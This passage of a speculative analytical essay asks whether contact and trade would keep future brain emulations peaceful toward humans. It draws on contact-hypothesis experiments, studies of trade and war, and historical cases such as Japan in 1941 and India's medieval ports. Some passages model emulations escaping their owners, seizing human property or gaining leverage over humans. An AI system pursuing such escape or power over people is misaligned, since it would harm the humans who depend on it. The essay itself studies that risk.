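In another experiment, Enos and Celaya showed 1,081 people online a set of sixteen faces, one of them racially ambiguous. Viewers rated that face as slightly more Black when it appeared among Black faces, and slightly more white when it appeared among white ones, than when the faces were mixed. The shift was only about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. If people judge emulations the same way, an emulation might look a little less human because it lives among other emulations.

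Designers of a virtual habitat can easily seat anybody next to anybody, so a meeting room could place humans among emulations instead of along the opposite wall. But this only helps in rooms that humans enter, and most emulations might never work in one.

### Contact without nearness

Emulations could get to know humans even while living in software. Among the registered experiments that Lowe reviewed, the online ones had effects 0.25σ larger than those that brought people together in person. The difference remained after he adjusted for the length of contact and how soon researchers measured the results. In one of the online experiments, Rossiter and Carlson had some Americans discuss the 2020 election with a supporter of the other party and others write an essay about it alone. Three days later, those who had talked were 0.36σ less hostile to the other party.

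Lowe is cautious about this because only seven of his 41 experiments were online. Six of the seven used only text messages. Six brought together supporters of rival political parties, and the other, on religion, also found strong benefits. People may be less anxious online, in which case contact through a screen really would be better. But researchers may also run online experiments more carefully, and participants may find it easier to guess the hoped-for answer and give it. Lowe would like someone to settle this by randomly assigning people to meet online or in person.

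Contact is also more likely to work between supporters of two political parties than between humans and emulations. Party supporters usually share a country and a language, and they can change parties. An emulation can't become a biological human, and a human can become an emulation only by having their brain scanned. Still, the results suggest that people can become less hostile without being in the same room, and that text, which suits fast emulations best, may be enough.

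Some emulations might stay friendly toward humans without exchanging messages with them. Psychologists use the term extended contact for knowing that a member of one's own group has a friend in the other group. In *The Extended Contact Hypothesis*, Zhou and colleagues (2019) combined 115 studies and found a correlation of 0.25 between extended contact and better attitudes toward the other group. The correlation fell to 0.17 when they removed the contribution of people's own friendships with that group. Squaring these correlations shows that extended contact accounts for about 6% of the variation in attitudes, or 3% with those friendships removed.

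Even the smaller figure may overestimate the effect. Tolerant people tend to have tolerant friends, who are likely to have friends in other groups, so the correlation could arise without anyone changing their mind.

Community programmes offer a better test, though their results differ. In Nigeria, researchers think the programme for farmers and pastoralists reached residents who took no part partly because they could see what others were doing. In Lebanon, researchers surveyed the parents of Lebanese and Syrian teenagers who had spent twelve weeks in classes together, and mostly found no change. Lowe suggests that children may influence their parents less than they influence each other.

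Extended contact might work unusually well inside a family of copies, because an emulation would almost certainly like anyone a recent copy of it liked, which isn't true of ordinary friends. A single slow member could then keep up a friendship with a human and tell a million relatives about it. This would have less effect on other families, who would have the usual reasons to ignore whom a stranger likes.

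### Contact that nobody needs

Some of the earliest evidence for the contact hypothesis came from places where people could not avoid each other. *Intergroup Contact Theory*, by Müller, Ninković and colleagues, describes a survey of white American merchant seamen from the 1940s, when crews had recently become racially mixed. Sailors on a mixed ship had to work together to stay alive, and they couldn't leave until it reached port. Those who had never sailed with a Black crewmate were the most prejudiced, and those who had done so on four or more voyages were the least. Birthplace and education made little difference. Prejudiced sailors may have avoided mixed ships, so the survey doesn't prove that the voyages changed them.

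Contact in a virtual habitat would be nearly the opposite of contact on a ship, because an emulation could meet a human whenever it liked, without travel or physical risk, and could leave just as easily.

Emulations could visit a human's dining room in an instant, so more of them might try it than if they had to travel, as Mousa's footballers had to do to reach Mosul.

The option to leave would do harm, because contact between hostile groups often starts badly. Müller and colleagues report that some of the Christian players told Mousa's organizers that they didn't want Muslims, who would "ruin the league". By about mid-season, players were collecting money to pay their Muslim teammates' taxi fares. If the Christians could have moved to an all-Christian team after the first week, many might never have warmed to their Muslim teammates. The people who most need contact may also be the least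 likely to choose it. When a new season came, many players from the all-Christian teams declined to sign up once they heard that their team might be mixed.

Suppose one emulation in ten chooses to spend time with humans, and contact has the average effect Lowe found for contact alone. On an evenly divided question, support for humans among all emulations would rise by 0.4 percentage points, compared with four if every emulation had contact. Most of those who chose contact would probably have supported humans anyway, so even this small gain would be less useful in persuading opponents.

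*A comparative multi-method re-analysis of the longitudinal evidence for causal intergroup contact* (Friehs, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people make their own contacts. It uses 31 sets of surveys, each with at least three rounds, covering 33,348 people in total. Researchers usually test whether people who report more contact in one round have better attitudes in the next, after allowing for their starting attitudes. Analysed this way, the surveys seemed to show that good contact improves attitudes and bad contact worsens them.

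A lasting trait can affect every round of a study. Somebody with strongly authoritarian views, for example, may avoid foreigners and dislike them year after year. With the usual method, the influence of this trait can look like an effect of contact. Friehs and colleagues therefore compared people with their own averages, to test whether somebody who had more contact than usual for them later liked the other group more than usual. They found no sign of this. A different correction, which takes account of people's earlier contact and attitudes, gave no sign of an effect either. People with more contact were still friendlier on the whole, but this could be because friendly people seek contact.

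These surveys could have missed an effect that faded before the next round of questions, and they don't overturn the results of the experiments, in which researchers chose who met whom. But they are the better guide to virtual habitats, where emulations would choose for themselves whether to meet humans. Those who liked humans might see them often, and the rest might seldom do so.

Emulations living in virtual habitats could meet humans but would not need to. Something else would have to create that need, such as a job that required a human colleague. Shared courts and banks would also bring the two groups into contact, though lawsuits seldom lead to friendship.

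### When the weaker side makes friends

Friendship may also mean something different when one side decides what the other gets. In *The Irony of Harmony*, Saguy and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned people to a strong or a weak group in the laboratory and let the strong group divide course credits between the two. Before the division, the groups met and talked about either what they had in common or how they differed. Members of the weak group expected fairer treatment if they had talked about what they had in common, but the strong group treated them less fairly than they expected.

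Saguy and colleagues also surveyed Arab citizens of Israel. Those who had more positive contact with Jews liked them better and thought them fairer, and people who thought them fairer were less likely to support changes that would make the two groups more equal. Pleasant contact could therefore harm a weak group if it led the group to trust people who did not intend to give anything up.

Later studies make this effect look much weaker. Reimer and Sengupta (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact*, combined 98 studies of 213,085 people from disadvantaged groups. People who had more contact with the advantaged group perceived slightly less injustice, with a correlation of −0.07. They were also slightly less likely to support policies that would help their own group (−0.07) or to join in collective action such as protests and petitions (−0.06). Each correlation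 accounts for at most half a per cent of the variation, and roughly a quarter to a third of the studies found correlations in the opposite direction.

Pleasant contact may not cause these small correlations. People who have many good experiences with the advantaged group tend to have fewer bad ones, and the bad ones may be what makes people angry enough to protest. When Reimer and Sengupta controlled for negative contact, positive contact was no longer associated with the three outcomes.

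Contact can also make the weaker group more aware of what it lacks. Reimer and Sengupta cite a study in which Inuit in Canada who had more exposure to non-indigenous Canadians perceived more discrimination against their group than those who lived in relative isolation. So humans could not rely on friendliness to keep a mistreated group of emulations quiet, and quiet would not prove that the emulations were content.

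### Emulations as somebody's property

The first emulations might have less power than humans. If the law treated them as software, a company could own them, decide how long they worked, sell copies of them and switch them off. Hanson advises against this arrangement. Owners and emulations would still have contact under it, and that contact might be frequent at first because the emulations would be doing human jobs for human employers.

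Such contact would clearly fail Allport's first condition, equal status. It would also give the emulation many reasons for resentment that it would not have if it rarely saw its owner. The owner would want longer hours and fewer pauses, and would win every disagreement. An emulation that remembered earning a salary and voting would see every day that its owner still did both.

Kindness would not remove the problem. An owner who chatted about shared memories and promised to look after an emulation would raise its expectations, as in Saguy's experiment. If the emulation then learned that the company was selling it, or that the owner had deleted a copy to save on hardware, it would feel betrayed, because it had expected better from a friend than from a stranger.

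There is some evidence that bad encounters matter more than good ones. Barlow and colleagues (2012), in *The Contact Caveat*, surveyed Australians about Black Australians, Muslims and asylum seekers, and white Americans about Black Americans. Negative contact was linked to higher prejudice more strongly than positive contact was linked to lower prejudice. Suppose, for illustration, that one bad meeting undoes three good ones. A group would then become friendlier if more than 75% of its meetings were good, and more hostile if fewer than 75% were. Workmates might well stay above 75%, but it is hard to see how emulations and their owners would.

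Barlow's surveys have the same weakness as other surveys, since people who are already prejudiced may provoke more bad encounters or remember more of them. When Friehs and colleagues, whose team included Barlow, applied their stricter methods, negative contact no longer predicted later attitudes any better than positive contact did. The case for grievance between owner and owned therefore depends more on the fact that ownership would produce so much bad contact than on the claim that such contact is especially powerful.

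Copying would make resentment toward owners a bigger problem. If an owner mistreats an emulation on Monday and makes 1,000 copies of it on Tuesday, all the copies will remember the mistreatment. They would remember kindness just as well, but humans may not have time to keep up a friendship with each copy, and a grudge can last without any contact. Frequent contact would also teach an owned emulation about its owner's habits and security, which would help it escape if it ever decided to.

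Befriending emulations might not lead humans to end an unequal arrangement by demanding rights for them. *Some of My Best Friends Are Black* (Jackman and Crane, 1986) examined a similar case using a national survey of Americans. White people who had Black friends felt warmer towards Black people than other white people did, but the two groups differed much less in their views on government policies to reduce racial inequality. Selection should have widened the gap in policy views, because white people who already supported such policies were presumably more likely to make Black friends.

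A human owner could therefore be sincerely fond of an emulation and still vote against freeing it, because freeing it, unlike being fond of it, would cost him whatever it was worth.

### Emulations in power

If emulations later controlled most of the wealth and the courts, the same studies would apply with the roles reversed. Humans would be the weaker side, and pleasant contact might mislead them. A human whose emulated brother called every Sunday might see no need for stronger legal protection, even while humans still had enough influence to obtain it. Reimer and Sengupta's tiny correlations suggest that most people would not become complacent so easily, but if the chance to bargain was short, a few years of complacency could be enough to miss it.

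Jackman and Crane's finding is more worrying in this second stage. Friendship seems to affect people's feelings more than their votes on how to divide resources, and humans would need protection from harmful laws more than from rudeness.

Powerful emulations might also tire of humans. Lowe reports that the Lebanese teenagers became less willing to attend a Syrian cultural event, possibly because they had had enough of the other group after weeks of classes together. Emulations might tire sooner, because the difference in speed would make even a polite meeting a burden.

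Many of these meetings would also be about money. If Hanson is right that humans would live on investments, emulations would often know them as creditors, landlords or shareholders. A poor emulation working to repay a loan might see its human lender mainly as someone who takes part of its wages without working. The two would meet often and be legal equals, but they would not share a goal.

Grievances from the first stage could last into the second. Emulations who began as property might be among the oldest and best connected when emulations took control, and their copies would remember the same treatment. If their owners had already sped them up to 1,000 times human speed, they would have experienced another 1,000 years as property for each year a human parliament took to free them.

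## Statistics and cases on trade and war between states

Emulations with old grievances might still keep the peace if they had too much to lose by breaking it. States are a natural test case because they trade, bear grudges and can kill each other's people, and researchers have decades of records on their trade and conflicts. Most studies count militarized disputes, which range from displays of force, such as sending troops to a border, through blockades and attacks, to wars with at least 1,000 military deaths. In *Make Trade Not War?*, Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) looked at every pair of countries in each year from 1950 to 2000. They found such a dispute 0.45% of the time, and about 5% of the time for countries less than 1,000 km apart. Fewer than one in five of the disputes were wars.

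### Peace also causes trade

Countries that trade heavily might fight less because they trade, or they might trade more because they don't fight. War certainly reduces trade. Thoenig (2024), in *Trade in the shadow of war*, reports Glick and Taylor's estimate that wars between 1870 and 1997 cut trade between the warring countries by 85%, and that trade took about ten years to recover. Martin and his co-authors still found a fall of more than a third when they included milder disputes.

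Trade can fall even without a war. In 2002 and 2003, France opposed the American plan to invade Iraq. Trade between France and the United States then fell by about 9%, though there was no chance of a war between them. *Rivalries, War, and Trade* (Garfinkel, Linask and Zylkin, 2025) finds that countries that see each other as military threats trade less whether or not they go to war. So low trade between enemies may only be an effect of their enmity.

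Good relations between governments can also produce both trade and peace. Allies sign trade agreements and rarely attack each other, so they would look like evidence for the commercial peace even if their trade did nothing to restrain them. Ignoring distance, by contrast, makes trade look more dangerous than it is, because neighbours trade more than distant countries do and also have more to fight over, such as borders and ethnic minorities.

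Political scientists argued throughout the 1990s about whether trade reduces conflict between states. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that pairs of countries that traded more had fewer disputes, while Katherine Barbieri found that they had more. Martin and colleagues point out that Barbieri did not adjust for distance, which may explain her result. They also criticize both sides for not testing a model in which trade and war affect each other. According to *For better trade, give peace a chance* (2010), Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny later re-examined the assumptions behind such models and concluded that peace allows trade to flourish, rather than trade producing peace. Hover, Buchenrieder and Sokolsky (2025), in *Economic interdependence and the likelihood of war*, reviewed studies from 1977 to 2022 and still found two schools with opposite conclusions. They think researchers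 have paid too little attention to the conditions under which trade restrains countries.

### Cheaper flights as a natural experiment

Researchers can't randomly assign countries to trade with each other, so Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, used air transport, which had raised some countries' trade for reasons unrelated to their politics. Their data covered pairs of countries from 1962 to 2014.

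Air freight became much cheaper from the 1960s onwards, thanks to long-range jets and dedicated freight planes. This helped some pairs of countries far more than others, depending on how much shorter the air route was than the sea route. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which the think tank's Philip Luck wrote with Christopher Meissner, one of the paper's authors, gives two examples. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq travels about 14,000 km, while a plane flies less than 3,000 km. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so planes made little difference to trade between them.

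The researchers first estimate how much each pair of countries' trade rose just because flying became cheaper. They then test whether the pairs with larger rises of this kind had fewer conflicts. Better relations between two governments can't distort the first step, because they don't change the distance between the countries by air or sea.

Feng and colleagues find that trade makes conflict less likely and less intense. According to CSIS, doubling the trade between two countries cuts their chance of a militarized conflict by about 30% and makes their governments less likely to see each other as threatening rivals. The largest effects were in East and Southeast Asia.

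Martin and colleagues put the average yearly risk of a dispute between two countries less than 1,000 km apart at 4.46% in 2000. If the risk stayed the same every year, the pair would have about a 60% chance of at least one dispute in twenty years. Cutting the yearly risk by 30%, to 3.1%, would reduce this to about 47%. That is a large benefit for a trade policy, but the neighbours would still have an almost even chance of a dispute, and humans would not feel safe with the same odds of losing everything.

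The researchers also checked their result against a more sudden change. In 1985 the Soviet Union began opening its airspace to foreign airlines, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia. Trade between the affected countries rose sharply, and CSIS reports that this second test gave the same result as the first. But the opening was partly political. Soderlund (2020) explains that the Soviets wanted the foreign currency that airlines paid in fees, but were also turning towards the West as the Cold War ended. Those better relations could have made conflict less likely even without more trade. Many of the affected pairs, such as West Germany and Japan, were also very unlikely to fight each other anyway.

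The main method assumes that cheaper flights affected conflict only through trade. If they also brought more tourists, students and business travellers, some of the peace may have come from personal contact, and the 30% figure would combine the effects of both restraints in Hanson's argument. This matters more to anyone who hopes trade alone would be enough than to Hanson, who advised having both. Planes also carry soldiers and bombs, which could make distant countries more able to fight, and that could hide part of the benefit of trade.

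It also assumes that countries with long sea routes and short air routes were not becoming more peaceful for some other reason. In East Asia, for example, long wars ended and China opened its economy during the same decades. Feng and colleagues report that their result holds after checks for many such explanations, but nobody can check for all of them.

The estimate may also depend on what planes carry. Air freight suits light, valuable goods like electronics better than coal or wheat. A country that loses its supplier of a specialised component may struggle to find another, while a lost wheat supplier is easier to replace because many countries sell wheat. Emulations would have more reason to keep the peace if humans sold them goods that were hard to get elsewhere.

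Even with these doubts, this is better evidence than the older correlations, and it favours Hanson's view. It also concerns armed conflict, which the contact experiments could hardly measure.

### Who has to care about the losses

If the people who lose from a broken trade relationship have no power over their government, it might ignore their losses. Ito (2025) tests this in *Trade and War, Revisited* with data from 1976 to 2014. Between two democracies, more trade goes with fewer disputes. The effect is only about a quarter as large when one of the two states is authoritarian, and there is no sign of it when both are.

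Ito's explanation is that voters, firms and consumers who would lose from a war can remove a democratic government that starts one, while a dictator has less reason to listen to them. The data can't prove this, because democracies resemble each other in many ways besides having elections. Ito compares each pair of countries with itself over time, but he has no cause of changes in trade that is as independent of politics as cheaper flights are.

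The effect he found is also small. Doubling the trade between two democracies lowers their yearly chance of a dispute by a few hundredths of a percentage point. The average yearly chance for all pairs of countries is about 0.44%, so this is a reduction of roughly a tenth, compared with 30% in the study of air transport.

If Ito is right, the outcome would depend on whether the emulations who gained from dealing with humans had any say in politics. These emulations would mostly be slow ones, so they might have very little say if voting power depended on speed.

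Trade may also do more to preserve good relations than to repair bad ones. *The Glue of Peace*, a 2026 conference paper by Lee, divides relations between states into rivalry, a cold peace without open hostility, and a warmer peace with cooperation. In data from 1901 to 2016, economic ties seldom ended rivalries. Rivals expect hostility to interrupt their trade, so they put little value on future gains from it, and they see dependence on an enemy as a weakness. But after a rivalry ends, economic ties help keep the peace and make it warmer.

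This seems to conflict with Feng's finding that trade makes rivalry less likely, but trade could prevent new rivalries without ending old ones. If so, a good time to begin trading with emulations on fair terms would be at the start, when they and humans have no history of war with each other. Trade would probably do much less to reduce rivalry if humans first owned emulations and traded with them as equals only after a revolt.

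### Trading with somebody else

Countries lose less from a war if they can keep trading with everyone except the enemy. Martin and colleagues use this to explain why the large growth in world trade after 1970 did not make neighbours more peaceful.

In the model, two countries negotiate over a dispute. Neither knows exactly how well the other would do in a war, so each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal. If war would do both of them great harm, they are more willing to give way and will usually settle. If it would do little harm, they bluff harder and the talks are more likely to fail.

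Thoenig's later paper gives a simple formula for the cost. Let b be the share of a country's spending that goes on imports from its rival, and m the share that goes on imports from all other countries. In a full-scale war between equals, the cost to the country, as a share of its consumption, is roughly

D + Rb − (D − T)m

Based on past wars, Thoenig sets the damage to a country's productivity (D) at 8%, the rise in the cost of trading with the enemy (R) at 46.1%, and the rise in the cost of trading with everyone else (T) at 2.6%. Imports from other countries reduce the cost of the war because a country with damaged factories can buy more from abroad.

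Suppose a country spends 10% of its money on goods from its rival and 20% on imports from other countries. War with the rival would cost it about 11.5% of its consumption. If it instead spends 2% on its rival's goods and 28% on other imports, the cost falls to about 7.4%. The country is just as open to trade, but it has less reason to make concessions to its rival.

Martin and colleagues estimate that the growth of trade between 1970 and 2000 raised the yearly risk of a dispute between close neighbours by about a fifth, from 3.67% to 4.46%. Direct trade between neighbours lowered the risk, but their growing trade with the rest of the world raised it by more. The effects were very small for countries more than 2,000 km apart.

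Other researchers disagree. Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019) quotes the abstract of a study of the same half-century, which found that openness to global trade made conflict less likely, especially between distant countries. Ito could replicate Martin's pattern using trade and conflict from the same year, but not using trade from four years earlier, which is a better test because a dispute can't reduce the trade that came before it. He also found errors in a variable that Martin and colleagues had used to separate cause from effect, and their method no longer worked once he corrected them. In Martin's own results, the benefit of direct trade disappears when each pair of countries is compared only with itself over time, which Martin and colleagues blame on poor records of trade between enemies. So the fifth is doubtful, though it remains plausible that countries with other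 trading partners lose less from a quarrel.

Emulations would have excellent alternatives to trading with humans, because they would trade mostly with one another. If a city of emulations bought 1% of what it uses from humans and 60% from other emulation cities, it would lose little by breaking with humans. If it took human property by passing a law, there would also be no war damage, so D would be close to zero and the city would lose little beyond that 1%.

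The other cities could change this by refusing to trade with the attacker. In Thoenig's formula, trade with third parties increases the losses from war if T is greater than D, which would happen if outsiders stopped trading with a country that started a war. The other emulation cities could take away sixty times as much trade as humans could. Humans might therefore be safer if many cities depended on each other and agreed to punish any city that robbed its humans. The cities would need a reason to carry out the punishment, since each would also lose by stopping trade.

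If all emulations acted together, there would be no third parties to punish them. In Martin's model, though, cheaper trade always makes war less likely when there are only two blocs. This result depends on the blocs buying more from each other as trade gets cheaper, whereas emulations would buy a growing share of everything from other emulations.

An attacker may also be able to restore lost trade quickly. *Come sail your ships around me* (2026) studies the Houthi attacks on shipping in the Red Sea, which sharply reduced trade that normally passes through the Suez Canal. Shipping companies adapted, and trade between the affected countries recovered within months. The study concludes that fear of losing trade may deter countries less than liberal theories predict. Emulations could adapt even faster in some kinds of work, because they could copy someone who already had the missing skill.

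### When one side needs the trade more

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that trade gives power to whichever side could more easily do without it. He was thinking largely of Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, but less than 2% of Germany's trade was with Bulgaria. Stopping the trade would have caused a crisis in Bulgaria, while Germany would only have had to buy some tobacco elsewhere. Germany could therefore ask Bulgaria for political favours without threatening to invade.

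Hirschman also suggested measuring how concentrated a country's trade is by adding up the squares of its partners' shares. A country with one partner scores 1, and a country with a hundred equal partners scores 0.01. Ito multiplies a version of this score by the amount of trade between two countries to estimate how much one depends on the other. He finds that a country is less likely to start a dispute with a partner it depends on by this measure, though again this does not hold if the country has an authoritarian government.

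A human community that bought its power, medicine and computing from one emulation city would score close to 1, while the city might score close to 0.01, so only the humans would have a strong economic reason to avoid a quarrel. The city could raise its prices or demand changes to the law, and the humans would usually have to agree.

A party that would lose too much from a fight gives way before anyone sends troops, so dependence can lower the number of conflicts while the stronger side gets most of what it wants. In statistics on disputes, this would count as peace. The contact hypothesis and the commercial peace both concern whether people attack each other, but humans would also care about the terms on which emulations left them alone.

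Humans might have the leverage at first, because they would own the power stations and chip factories that emulations need, and they would be tempted to use it. But trade can also shift the balance of power. Zeng (2024), in *Microchips and sneakers*, argues that the pacifying effect of trade can fade as the weaker state gains power from trading. Emulations could spend the wages humans paid them on more hardware, so humans would be helping to strengthen a side that might later not need them.

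Thoenig describes how a country that buys less from its rival suffers less if they fight, but also makes a fight more likely, because both have less to lose. Humans who kept their own farms and generators would be harder to starve or blackmail, but if they sold less to emulations as a result, emulations would lose less by attacking them.

### Fear of losing trade

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that whether trade discourages war depends on leaders' expectations of future trade. In a 1996 article and his book *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), he claims that dependence on trade restrains a country while its leaders expect the trade to continue. If they expect to lose it, the same dependence gives them a reason to attack while they still can, either to seize what they need or to stop a decline in their power. In the attack-or-trade inequality, the attacker's forecast of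 s therefore matters more than this year's trade.

One of Copeland's main cases is Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. Japan had little oil and bought most of what it used from America. In July 1941 the American government froze Japanese assets, and within days the freeze had become an oil embargo. Japan had enough oil in storage for perhaps two years. Its leaders didn't expect the trade to resume unless they gave up their conquests in China, so they decided to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies and to attack the American fleet that could have stopped them. Copeland traces their fears about trade to the early 1930s, when the United States and the British Empire raised barriers to Japanese goods.

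Critics answer that Japan had largely brought the embargo on itself. It had been at war in China since 1937 and had just occupied southern Indochina when the Americans froze its assets. Years of heavy dependence on American oil had not stopped it from doing either. If Japan's leaders wanted an empire regardless of trade, their conquests explain both the loss of trade and the war, and their expectations about trade explain mainly when and whom they attacked. The statistics have the same problem, since hostility destroys trade.

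Copeland's theory still seems right about the effect of the embargo. As Japan used up its oil, waiting looked worse every month. Similarly, if humans supplied emulations with power and chips and threatened to cut them off whenever they disagreed, the emulations would have a reason to take the power stations. A credible promise to keep selling would restrain them better than the threat.

If humans lost their usefulness, Copeland's theory suggests that they might be the ones to attack, probably early, because they would expect worse terms every year. Emulations would have less reason for fear. Japan feared losing oil that it could not replace, but emulations would stop hiring humans because they had found something better. They wouldn't be desperate, and the main danger from them would be that nothing held them back any more.

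### 1914

Trade did not prevent the First World War, although European economies were closely connected. Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1913. The totals alone in Thoenig's long-run data show no simple pattern. In the late nineteenth century, trade grew and military conflicts were common. Trade and conflict both fell between the wars, and after 1945 trade grew rapidly while conflicts became rarer.

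Norman Angell had said that a war between such economies would ruin even the winners, and later estimates support him. Glick and Taylor calculate that the Second World War cost the average country that fought in it the equivalent of 6.6% of GDP every year forever, and that lost trade increased that cost by more than a third. Leaders started both world wars anyway, some because they expected a short war and some because they thought the alternative was worse.

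German generals were especially worried about Russia, whose army and railways were growing quickly. They thought Germany could win a war in 1914 but perhaps not by 1917. German businessmen could reasonably have replied that Germany would gain by waiting. The industrialist Hugo Stinnes said in 1911 that a few more years of peace would make Germany the economic master of Europe. The generals' view counted for more in the 1914 crisis, so even a country with much to gain from continued trade may go to war if its leaders are thinking about military power.

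In a 2012 article on the First World War, Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu defended the idea that trade promotes peace. They argued that the western European powers, whose economies were closely connected, had settled their earlier crises, and that the war began further east, among countries with weaker economic ties. For example, Austria-Hungary had closed its border to Serbian livestock in 1906, and Serbia had found other buyers. Alliances then drew in countries that traded heavily with each other.

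They may be right about where trade was weakest, but Germany and Britain still fought for four years. If two emulation cities went to war over something unrelated to humans, humans on excellent terms with both could be cut off from one and attacked by the other.

German fears of Russia are also a warning about changes in power. Russia needed years to build railways and train soldiers. In Hanson's forecast, the emulations' economy doubles every month, so a general who wanted to strike before the balance of power changed would have only weeks to decide.

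### Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine traded heavily before their conflict began. In 2012, Russia bought 25.7% of Ukraine's exports and supplied 32.4% of its imports, according to Korovkin and Makarin, whose work Thoenig describes. Russia still seized Crimea in 2014. By 2016 the two shares had fallen to 9.9% and 13.1%. When Russia launched its full invasion in 2022, the countries had much less trade left to lose, partly because of the earlier fighting.

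A supporter of the commercial peace could say that the fall in trade removed a restraint on Russia. This may be true of the 2022 attack, but it can't explain the one in 2014. Ukraine also depended more on the trade than Russia did, as in Hirschman's theory, and Russia was the one that attacked. More generally, Ito finds that a country is more likely to use force against another if it has the larger economy.

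Russia had more at stake with the rest of Europe. It supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021, and its central bank kept roughly $300 billion of its reserves in Western countries, which froze the money within days of the invasion. Trade also gave Russia leverage, because European governments had to consider how they would heat homes without its gas. CSIS, which thinks trade promotes peace on average, accepts that Europe's reliance on Russian gas was an exploitable weakness.

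Russia's frozen reserves resemble Hanson's shared financial institutions more closely than the gas trade does. Russia's government had kept a large part of its savings where its opponents could freeze them, and it invaded anyway. It may have expected a quick victory and a weak response. Emulations with money in the same funds as humans could make the same mistake, or they could decide, like Russia's leaders, that they wanted something else more than the money.

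Models that include only economic motives leave out other reasons for war. Thoenig calculates how much one country would have to concede to another to avoid a full-scale war if leaders cared only about consumption. For Ukraine in 2018, the concession is about 1% of its consumption, and for nearby countries in general it averages about 0.1%. A small concession could have kept the peace if Russia's leaders had cared only about consumption, but they wanted control of Ukraine's territory and politics. Emulations might also want something that humans could not concede a little at a time, such as control of the courts or an end to human ownership of emulations.

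Both wars make it hard to believe that a large volume of trade would be enough to protect humans. They don't show that trade is useless, because trade could lower the risk of war by 30% and still often fail to prevent it, and we don't see the wars that it prevented.

### States stay useful to each other

Trade is probably a better restraint between states than it would be between humans and emulations, mainly because a state rarely becomes useless to its trading partners within a few years. A country may lose an industry to competitors, but it still has workers and land, and its partners can't make unlimited copies of either. It took an armed conflict to cut the share of Ukraine's exports going to Russia by more than half in four years.

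Human work could lose its importance much faster. Suppose emulations get 10% of what they use from humans, the amount humans supply stays the same, and the emulations' economy doubles every month. After a year, humans would supply about 0.002% of what emulations use. No pair of states in the data has experienced a change like this. Martin and colleagues compare trade with conflict four years later, so they could not have detected a change that fast.

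It also matters whether we count total trade or its share of the economy. Ito uses total trade, while Martin and colleagues use imports as a share of GDP. For most countries, the two rise and fall together closely enough that either will do. In this example, humans' total trade with emulations wouldn't fall, but its share of the economy would, so we would predict no extra danger from the first measure and a great deal from the second. The share is probably the better guide to how much an average emulation would notice if the trade stopped.

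If the 30% estimate also works in reverse, so that risk rises when trade falls, a tenfold drop in total trade would more than triple the yearly risk of conflict. However, Feng and colleagues studied trade that was growing because transport became cheaper, and a partner who is losing interest in trade might behave differently from one who is gaining it.

States also have reasons to avoid war that have nothing to do with trade. The attacker loses soldiers, its own cities may be destroyed, and it may have to govern millions of hostile people afterwards. Trade adds to these already strong deterrents. Emulations who could take human property by changing the law would face few of them, so trade would have to provide most of the deterrence.

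States have their own borders, armies and courts, and keep them even when they lose a trading partner. Humans who lived on shares in emulation companies would have to rely on the emulations' courts, so their position would be closer to that of a minority trading within another group's society.

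## Historical cases of minorities and owners who lost their economic role

Trading minorities have often lived among people who could easily overpower them. Some lived in peace for centuries. Others, such as the Chinese in Indonesia and South Asians in East Africa, suffered repeated attacks even though their neighbours used the goods and credit they supplied. *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha 2013) tries to explain the difference with evidence on Hindus and Muslims in South Asia.

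### India's medieval ports

Muslims dominated shipping across the Indian Ocean from about the eighth century to the seventeenth because of the hajj, the yearly pilgrimage to Mecca. It created an enormous textile market that only Muslims could enter, and Hindu merchants could not build another of the same size. Hindus who wanted to sell cloth overseas therefore needed Muslim shippers. By the early eighteenth century, European competition had ended Muslim dominance of shipping.

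Jha asked whether the old ports were still more peaceful long afterwards. He identified 59 towns that traded overseas in the medieval period without European involvement, and counted Hindu-Muslim riots from 1850 to 1950. About 10% of these ports had at least one riot, compared with about 40% of other towns. After adjusting for geography and political history, he estimates that the ports had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns over that century, and about half as many from 1950 to 1995. The ports were poorer and more religiously mixed than other towns, which should have made riots more likely.

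Muslim traders might have picked towns where people were already tolerant. To check this, Jha used the locations of medieval natural harbours, which ships needed for shelter from monsoon storms. Of the medieval ports, 81% had a natural harbour nearby, compared with 13% of other towns. A harbour is unlikely to make people tolerant except by attracting trade. The estimates based on harbours are in the same direction as his main result, but they are imprecise, and several could be due to chance.

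Comparisons between kinds of trade are more convincing. Thirteen of the ports had silted up and lost their shipping by 1901 but were about as peaceful as the rest, so current trade does not explain the peace. Towns that were overseas ports in 1907 were no more peaceful than other towns, and towns on inland trade routes tended to have more riots than average. Jha's explanation is that merchants can split a land route into short stages, but not an ocean crossing, so Hindus could take over Muslim trade on land one stage at a time. Towns with imperial mints, where Hindus and Muslims competed for the court's patronage, had about twice as many riots as similar towns, though not in every version of the comparison.

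Surat and Ahmedabad, two cities in Gujarat less than 140 miles apart, illustrate the difference. Muslims make up 12 to 13% of the population in both. Surat was a port for pilgrims, while Ahmedabad was a capital where Hindu and Muslim weavers depended on rich patrons. Ahmedabad's religious groups and castes lived in 356 walled enclosures and barred the gates at night. During the Gujarat riots of 2002, Ahmedabad had 24 days of violence in which more than 324 people died. A newspaper called Surat an "oasis of peace".

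Tolerance lasted for two centuries after the trade behind it ended, which is the most hopeful part of this case for biological humans. Jha thinks the ports had built customs and organizations that kept working, such as joint businesses, charities that served both religions, and associations that could respond together to a threat. In a 2005 survey, Muslims in districts run from a medieval port were about as wealthy as their non-Muslim neighbours. They were also seven percentage points less likely than Muslims in other towns to say their neighbourhood had a lot of conflict.

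However, after the Muslims in these ports lost their shipping, many moved into other specialised work, such as cutting gems or weaving silver thread, so the two groups still needed each other. The ports' customs had also developed over close to a thousand years. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed might take just as long by their own count to develop such customs, but the humans they dealt with would have only one year to learn them. If tolerance then lasted two centuries for the emulations, it would last 73 days for the humans.

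### Jha's conditions and what humans could offer

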